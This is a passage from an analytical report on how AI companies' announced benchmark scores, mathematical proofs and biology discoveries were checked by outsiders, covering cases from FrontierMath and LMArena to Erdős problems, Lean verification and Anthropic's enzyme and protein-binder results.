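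The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Language models did much of the matching, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. SPAR's method page, *How We Built This*, also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall average. That contradicts the 5.0 figure, and the discrepancy is unresolved.

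### What goes wrong in a rerun

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe the shared database that supplied the audit's test results in *Every Eval Ever*. They also reran 14 benchmarks on three small, old models that anyone can download (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon), and compared the results with those released by HELM, a Stanford University project. For each of the 42 pairings of model and benchmark, they checked whether each question received the same score both times, rather than comparing averages.

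Three comparisons failed because the two sides had used different questions from Entity-Matching, a test that draws on pairs of product listings. Both sides had used the same files, recipe and random seed, and had numbered their 1,000 examples identically, yet they had no examples in common. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different rows. Anyone who had matched the examples by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

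Among the other 39, the largest disagreement came from a fault in how a company had served the model Pythia. The published record of a reasoning test showed empty answers and a score of zero. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, and the software, following the test's settings, cut the answer off at the first line break, which left nothing to grade. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model through different software, it gave non-empty answers and scored low but above zero.

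Some disagreement is harmless. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the two sets of scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The recipe samples the model's words at random, so repeated runs should differ. If a model has a 4% chance of getting each item right, two independent runs will both succeed or both fail on an item with probability 0.04² + 0.96², or about 92%. A few other differences, mostly for Pythia, remain unexplained.

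HELM had no model to sell, so these faults show that wrong scores can arise without a commercial motive. The errors can also be large. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on the academic exam MMLU with one testing program and 48.8% with another. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists a gap of about 22 points between the developer's score for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro and a public leaderboard's, and another of 24.6 points that came from changing only the prompt template. According to *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), major papers give only a vague description of the software used to run a model, or none at all.

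Outsiders often reach an open model through a hosting company, and when Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond through several hosts, the scores varied by host. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. One never received the instruction about how hard the model should think, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Most of these faults lower the score, and Epoch found more problems with newer models. An outsider's low score in the first days after a release may therefore be less accurate than the one originally reported.

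An agent's scaffold, or harness, affects its score more than the wording of the prompt does. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

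Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had published. Reiter concludes that OpenAI "gamed" the benchmark, but allows that its changes could perhaps be justified. The rerun is good evidence that the published score was not comparable with other systems' scores, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead, since an ordinary choice of scaffold can produce a large gap.

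### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known failed rerun involves FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch. Its main part has 300 problems, which can take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model the public could not yet use. The next-best model had solved 2% of the problems. Candid.Technology reported that Mark Chen of OpenAI said o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

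Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a stronger internal scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems, but it is unclear how much each contributed. Epoch used 290 private problems from the February 2025 version of the benchmark, while OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, since OpenAI's 25% would be 45 of 180 problems and Epoch's 10% is 29 of 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, found that the public version was a different model.

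Chen's statement was probably true as worded, and it included the important condition. But OpenAI then released a different system under the same name, which encouraged people to attribute the 25% score to a product that had not achieved it. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated. That is a fair description of what customers got, although it treats the December and April systems as one.

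The episode is weak evidence of how good models are at mathematics today. Even 10% was five times the previous best, and by the time of Crouse's article, newer OpenAI models had overtaken o3. Epoch AI has since produced a second version of FrontierMath and labels the first "old", so neither figure should be compared with a current score.

### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

In the same month, Meta was criticised for a score on a different kind of test. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into ratings similar to those used in chess, which measure visitors' preferences and not necessarily scientific accuracy. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that investors were using the ratings to judge billions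 of dollars of investment.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena rating for Maverick, one of the new models. The rating came from real votes for a version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta had described the tested version as experimental, but a reader could easily miss this. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked far lower.

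At the end of the month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that a handful of companies could test several versions privately, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. They reported that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Private testing can raise a rating through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against an equal opponent. Fresh votes after the release would remove that advantage. If the versions really differ, the company gains a more lasting advantage, because it learns what visitors prefer and can choose the version that suits them.

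LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers and promised improvements, but disputed some of their facts. The paper had put the share of open-source models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena, now called Arena, put the share of open models at 40.9%. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since many models that anyone can download do not meet the stricter standards for open source. The correction matters for whether the leaderboard disadvantages open models, but it does not affect the objection to private testing. Singh and colleagues revised their paper on 12 May. Some of them worked at the research arm of Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

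### Setup, selection or fabrication

Differences in setup are known to explain the gap on LLaMA 65B and are the most likely explanation for the gaps on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Llama 4 is a case of selection, because Meta chose which version to test and which rating to advertise. The o3 case probably involves both, since OpenAI announced the result of an unusually expensive setup and later sold a different system. Selection is the more serious problem for readers, because they can allow for settings they know about but can't allow for 26 private results without knowing that they exist.

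None of these cases shows a company fabricating a score that no run had produced, and Chan considers outright fraud rare. But reruns are unlikely to catch a made-up score unless it is far from the real one. A made-up score of 86% for a model that really gets 84% would easily pass Epoch's z-test. To rule out fabrication, outsiders would need the developer's record of each question, answer and mark. Epoch publishes such records for its own runs on GPQA Diamond.

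## Announced results in mathematics and how they were checked

Outsiders can check a theorem from the written proof alone, whereas checking a benchmark score requires the model and its settings. False claims should therefore be easier to catch in mathematics than in most sciences. But a proof establishes only that the theorem is true, which is one of several claims in an announced discovery. Between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI went from an announcement that was discredited within days to proofs of some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

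### The Erdős posts of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind well over a thousand problems, some with cash prizes. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website, Erdős Problems, which marks each one as open or solved.

eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how OpenAI's staff came to announce ten solutions. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

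Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he hasn't seen a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers for the ten problems, which is useful but different from proving a result. Weil deleted the post. According to The Decoder, most of the other posts disappeared too, and the researchers admitted their mistake.

Bubeck's first post was accurate, and Sellke's was defensible. A colleague introduced the error by changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", before any journalist had reported the story.

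Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made the same mistake on Christmas Day 2025, when he announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős Problem 333 on its own. Hours later another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled it, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. That month Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

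### First Proof

One way to test whether a model can solve a problem, rather than look up the solution, is to ask questions whose answers have never been online. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had not released them. They posted the answers in encrypted form and unlocked them on 13 February. They took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for an AI company.

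This first round was an experiment, not a benchmark. Anyone could take part using any system, and the organisers did not grade the answers and could not verify how much people had helped the systems.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published its attempts on 14 February. The company initially believed its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it decided the answer was wrong. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, OpenAI said five answers (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct and several others were still under review. This was OpenAI's own summary of expert feedback, and nobody had formally graded the answers.

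According to the same post, OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The company conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The "five out of ten" result is therefore for a model working with some human steering.

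The second round fixed most of these weaknesses. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves in late May and early June. Each system got ten new problems, a 24-hour limit and no further human input. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams had built around public models. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, which carried random animal names in place of the systems' names. Each solution received at least two referee reports.

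On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This counts the best of four systems on each problem, so any one system succeeded on at most seven. One proof, in the study of equations with random terms, took a different route from the human solution and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

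The referees also noticed that the systems tended to write out the routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the required result. This makes AI proofs laborious to check. Several solutions to one problem reused phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, without citing that paper. By this round the project had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

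### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any arrangement of n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart cannot grow much faster than n.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives an arrangement with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Any such δ, however small, is enough to disprove the conjecture. One version of the proof yields a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin later showed that 0.014 works.

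Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Mathematicians can treat its points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly large number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more pairs of points at distance 1. Most specialists had believed the conjecture, so few had seriously looked for a counterexample.

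Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, who had objected to the posts of the previous October, wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. It gives a shorter and somewhat more general proof, which the mathematicians checked themselves, followed by comments from each author. One author, Daniel Litt, knew the relevant number theory and was quickly convinced that the model's proof was correct. Another, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, writes that he lacks the background to assess the argument in detail, and instead discusses what it implies about AI.

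OpenAI evidently chose the readers. Litt reports that Sellke and another member of its staff asked him to check the proof. Gowers first heard of the result from Bubeck, and the next morning he and the other authors received an email about it. This selection matters little for correctness, because OpenAI published the proof and any number theorist can read it, but it matters more for the praise, since a company can choose whom to ask and quote. Still, OpenAI consulted outsiders, including Bloom, before announcing anything this time, which is a large change from October.

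The companion paper is also more critical than a publicity document would be. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof improves our understanding of discrete geometry, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one with similar effort. She also points out that one success does not show how often AI has offered a proof and been wrong.

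OpenAI's post reports how often the model solved this problem with different amounts of computing power. It also mentions that the model had worked on a collection of Erdős problems, but not how many of those it failed to solve. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team gave that figure for its own agent, which solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine.

### The releases of October and November 2026

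In August, OpenAI released ten more results, on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. It said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

By 21 September a newer model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 problems.

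One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always gets within about 12% of the best split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly better result is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can do it unless efficient methods also exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Another paper proves that L = BPL, meaning that randomness does not help a computer with very little memory. A third proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

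Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of them. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. An earlier announcement reported a 45% success rate, but the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

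Gowers wrote in May that he had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, were counterexamples.

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest delivery plan that meets a list of constraints. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The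 disproof passed the proof checker Lean.

### Three ways to check a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. This process is called formal verification. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

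A specialist still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the proof, to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If someone carelessly uses natural numbers to write a conjecture about differences, the formal version may be easy to prove and mean something else. This reading is quick for the zeta function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function that was already in Lean's shared library. An outsider has also rerun the check. About 42% of the 372 results came with complete Lean proofs, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

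The other results depended on experts reading the proofs, at least until formal versions followed. Some also depend on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release, so a mistake in either would undermine it.

Expert reading is slow. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions of at most twelve pages each. At two reports per paper, October's 722 papers would need 1,444 reports, and the paper on the zeta function alone is 199 pages long. Readers can also be too generous at first, as OpenAI was with its answer to problem 2. But only expert readers can judge whether an argument contains a new idea and whether anyone can learn from it.

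The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI's help to read it, and she thought its citations were often irrelevant. She also found a completely new construction in the paper and expected mathematicians to learn a lot from that construction.

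Checking a proof with Lean or by careful reading does not necessarily reveal that the theorem is old. Lean would accept a correct proof of Problem 333 today, half a century after Erdős published his. Checking for novelty requires a literature search. Finding an earlier proof settles that the result is not new, but if the search finds none, the result is only probably new, with a probability that depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Language models are now very good at this kind of search, as GPT-5 had already demonstrated.

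Checking a proof can't show how much people helped or how many attempts failed. That information is only in the company's records. In September 2026 nine mathematicians formed AGMAI, an unpaid advisory group whose members include Gowers and Wood, after OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an external board. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies publish the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for each result, along with the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

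OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published the number of problems it had attempted, and its October post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. But it released prompts for only ten of the results and kept testing on an internal model.

### Who gets the credit

The paper that disproved the unit distance conjecture lists its author as "OpenAI". By convention, anyone listed as an author of a mathematics paper understands the argument, has verified it and takes responsibility for it. A company can take responsibility, but AGMAI's advice was written for cases in which even the people who prompted the model do not understand its proof. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for humans. Quanta Magazine reported in November that Anthropic, by contrast, lists its model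 Claude as an author.

Missing citations cause a related dispute. In the companion paper, Wood notes that the model's proof did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. When a human leaves out such work, colleagues assume that the author didn't know it. That is harder to assume of a model that is in some sense "familiar" with all of it, as Wood puts it. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, asks whether mathematicians who put their papers online for free meant to supply AI companies with headline results.

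Not everyone whose ideas appeared in the proofs objected. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions deeply creative. Priority can also be at stake before a company publishes anything. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own while rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were circulating. Biologists have also had a priority dispute.

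### Whether famous problems are a good test

On 11 September 2026, about a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to this use of AI in a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can solve major problems. But they argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because people could rarely reach one without it, and that mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof, teaching it and drawing out its ideas. They warn that if companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution will no longer be a reliable sign of understanding, and students will lose the problems they would have learned from. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week.

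OpenAI had already argued the opposite in its May announcement, calling mathematics a particularly clear testbed because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, open problems also have no answer key that could be wrong and, unless someone has overlooked a paper, no solution that the model could have memorised.

A Lean proof of a famous conjecture is about the strongest evidence there can be of what a model can do, and the medallists do not dispute it. They object to the race's effect on mathematics, which a correct proof does not address.

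Other mathematicians disputed the declaration's view of their subject. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, described a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding mainly in order to solve problems to those who solve problems mainly in order to understand. He placed himself in the first group and did not want to tell its members that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the goal but argued that universities had spent decades rewarding researchers for producing papers. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully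 understood.

The evidence on understanding is mixed so far. Soon after the unit distance result, Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. This is how a solved problem is supposed to help the field. The Unique Games proof, at least in its first days, was closer to what the medallists fear.

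Famous problems have another weakness as a test because the company decides which solutions to announce. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this by testing models on a random sample of conjectures made by human mathematicians. The success rate on such a sample is some evidence of how well a model handles ordinary open questions, and it counts the ones the model fails to answer.

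## Announced results in biology and medicine and how they were checked

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it or running it through Lean. Checking a claim about a new protein requires making the protein and testing it, which usually takes weeks. Checking a claim about a treatment requires patients and enough time to see how they do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) notes that most recent AI discoveries have come from fields where checking is relatively fast.

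A correct observation in biology can also mean very little by itself. A gene or molecule matters because of what it does in a cell, and nobody can reliably work that out from its sequence alone. According to Adaptyv, a Swiss company that tests proteins for other people, scientists who want to turn a designed protein into a drug must first produce it and show that it binds to its target. They then have to make it stable and manufacturable, show that it has the intended effect in living cells and in more realistic tissue models, and finally show that it is safe and effective. A company can announce a result after any of these steps, and the early ones cost the least.

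### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic presented a new biology laboratory and its first result in the post *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The post credits Claude with finding the system "autonomously" and "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria that turned out to be part of an immune system and is now the basis of gene editing.

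The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually look for new ones with software that searches for features chosen in advance, so they miss unusual features that nobody thought to list. People can notice such features, but they can't read billions of sequences. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes an attempt to have Claude notice them instead.

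About 950 agents worked through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins in 21 hours. Claude looked directly at the DNA near a reverse transcriptase in some jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It found a row of repeated units, each about 200 letters long, and a partner gene beside them. Anthropic named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The report also has evidence from phage-infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria that the repeats are highly active and appear as separate units of RNA.

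### Whether an unexplained pattern is a discovery

Anthropic does not know what the system does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which compares the company's documents, the technical report acknowledges that the researchers "have not shown that the RT [the enzyme] is active". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear. The system resembles CRISPR in the layout of its DNA, but nobody has shown that the two do anything similar.

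Some biologists were angry about the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by one of them, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who reviewed the report and whom Anthropic quotes, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

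Researchers in Japan noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but nobody showed experimentally that they were part of an immune system until 2007, and scientists didn't turn that system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012. Noticing the repeats was necessary, but it was a small part of the work. Anthropic's post lists CRISPR and two other famous cases that began with somebody noticing something odd, but it leaves out the oddities that came to nothing. It seems fair to call ART an early-stage discovery of a gene system. The phrase "enzyme system with properties reminiscent of CRISPR" encourages readers to expect a function that nobody has found.

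### Whether Mestre's team had found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022. He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Mestre said that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

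Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself, and Amodei mentioned a Stanford team that had found a system similar in some ways.

Both accounts can be true. Scientific credit normally goes to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic has a good claim to credit for the repeats. But the company was also making a claim about the model's capability, and in that context "novel" suggests that the model found something experts had missed. If Mestre is right, at least one group of experts had already found it. A literature search was enough to expose the Erdős claims of October 2025, but it could not have caught this problem because the team had not published its work. For the same reason, outsiders can't yet compare the two findings in detail.

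### How much people guided the search

Anthropic has described the human contribution in different ways. According to its post, the scientists contributed only "the initial prompt and the lab work", while Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, divides the work into two phases. In the first, the agents searched without human intervention and gave written reports to human reviewers. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The post's description fits only the first phase.

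People also decided where Claude should look. Mestre points out that Claude was given a fairly narrow problem (reverse transcriptases) and a dataset that experts had already computed. He told Anadolu that he would call the work AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached the result entirely independently of his team. Hunt reported for CNN that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

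The fact that people chose the enzyme family is only a weak objection to crediting Claude with the discovery, because a doctoral student whose supervisor chose the topic still gets credit for noticing something strange. It matters more who singled out ART, which was among several top candidates. If the reviewers picked it out of a long list, part of the scientific judgement was theirs. Yoon and colleagues cite the agents' session transcripts as evidence that Claude spotted the repeats itself. Outsiders would need the complete transcripts, including those for candidates that led to no finding, to judge how much of the selection Claude did.

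### Whether conversations with Claude played a part

Mestre's team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre told Anadolu that extensions also gave Claude access to parts of the team's research files on Google Drive and its Slack messages. He is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre says he can't tell whether his data played any part, but he has decided to stop using Claude.

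The overlap by itself is weak evidence of a leak, because many groups search the same kinds of DNA databases and, if Shipman is right, several had already noticed these systems without Claude's help. Yoon and colleagues also trace the detection of the pattern to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Those signals are consistent with the model detecting the pattern independently, but they might well also appear if its training data had contained a hint.

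Searching the training data for the team's unpublished material would be a direct check, but only Anthropic can run or authorize that search. In early October, Bot Mutiny found nothing in the public reporting that resolved the question. In the interview of 16 October, Mestre asked AI companies for clear rules on how long they keep data, explicit consent instead of vague default settings, and a strict separation between the data a model reads to answer a question and the data it trains on. He also wants researchers to be able to audit which connected services an agent can reach.

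### The protein binders

Five weeks before the enzyme announcement, on 18 August, Anthropic had published a biology result with much better outside checks. Claude had used open-source design programs that specialists already use to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. According to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Anthropic wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words describing how an expert runs such a project, but left Claude to choose where on the target to bind and which designs to submit.

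Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Anthropic shuffled the designs and removed any sign of which model had produced them or how highly Claude had ranked them. Adaptyv attached each design to a sensor and passed the target over it at five concentrations, looking for a signal that grew with the concentration. Twist made most of the designs again, in human cells, and ran its own measurements. Neither firm saw the other's data, and their results agreed for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured.

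The main result is that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound, and Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic produced the count of 354, although Adaptyv repeats it in its post. Adaptyv's tests alone had identified 336 binders. Anthropic removed one and added 19 after combining the two firms' data, using a rule it wrote after both had reported. It would have been better to set the rule beforehand, but the changes raised the rate only from 25.5% to 26.8%. Anthropic also released the measurements, so anyone can redo the count.

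The "14 of 15" figure doesn't show how much results varied between targets. Claude got only one binder from 30 designs for an enzyme called 15-PGDH, three weak ones from 90 for an artificial protein called BBF-14, and none from 90 for maltose-binding protein. The three easiest targets accounted for 175 of the 354 binders. On those three, 65% of designs bound, compared with 17% on the other twelve. Anthropic had also chosen a sixteenth target, but it clumped together during the tests and gave no usable result.

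Laboratory work was needed to tell the failures from the successes, because their computed scores were similar. Claude ranked its designs mainly with software that predicts how well two proteins fit together. When Anthropic later rescored all the designs, the median scores for the three least successful targets were 0.68 to 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, which 54 of 90 designs bound, was 0.72.

The firms measured whether the designs bind to their targets, but no one tested whether any design changes what its target does. No one determined a structure experimentally either, so every picture of a binder attached to its target is a prediction. Adaptyv states that the proteins are not real therapeutics and have completed only the first step.

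### Claude compared with human designers

Anthropic's post compares Claude's hit rates of 22% to 35% with the 10% to 15% that it calls typical. According to a footnote, the typical rate is the overall rate for designs on Proteinbase, an open database that Adaptyv runs. This comparison is rough because the hit rate depends heavily on the target. Adaptyv has held open competitions or hackathons on six of the targets, which allow a closer comparison.

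| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

If the competition entrants had submitted as many designs for each target as Claude did, at their own hit rates, about 57 of 450 (13%) would have bound. Of Claude's 450 designs, 144 (32%) bound, so an easier mix of targets can't explain its lead on these six.

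Other differences between Claude and the competition entrants might affect the comparison. The entrants included non-experts, and Claude had a computing budget of $10,000 for each single-target run and $50,000 for each run on 14 targets at once. Claude's reading list also included the results of four of the competitions. Shanehsazzadeh calls the comparison uncontrolled, notes that Anthropic ran no matched campaign with human experts, and does not claim that Claude's designs are better than those an expert would produce with the same tools and budget.

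The company's post, published the same day, was bolder, describing Claude as designing binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". The trade publication pharmaphorum left out "as well as" in its headline, *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

Adaptyv also went further than the technical report, writing that Claude had surpassed the hit rates of all Adaptyv's competitions and that Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH was more than three times the rate on Proteinbase. But the 15-PGDH comparison rests on one binder from Claude and one from Proteinbase, and Shanehsazzadeh found no significant difference on either 15-PGDH or EGFR. Adaptyv sells tests to people who design proteins, so it gains if more of them start using AI, which is a reason to trust its blinded measurements more than its commentary.

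The best head-to-head evidence concerns a single design. Adaptyv remade the winning entry from the RBX1 competition and tested it alongside Claude's designs. Scientists measure binding strength by the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. The value was 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's top-ranked design and 45 nanomolar for the competition winner.

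### Microsoft's diagnostic system

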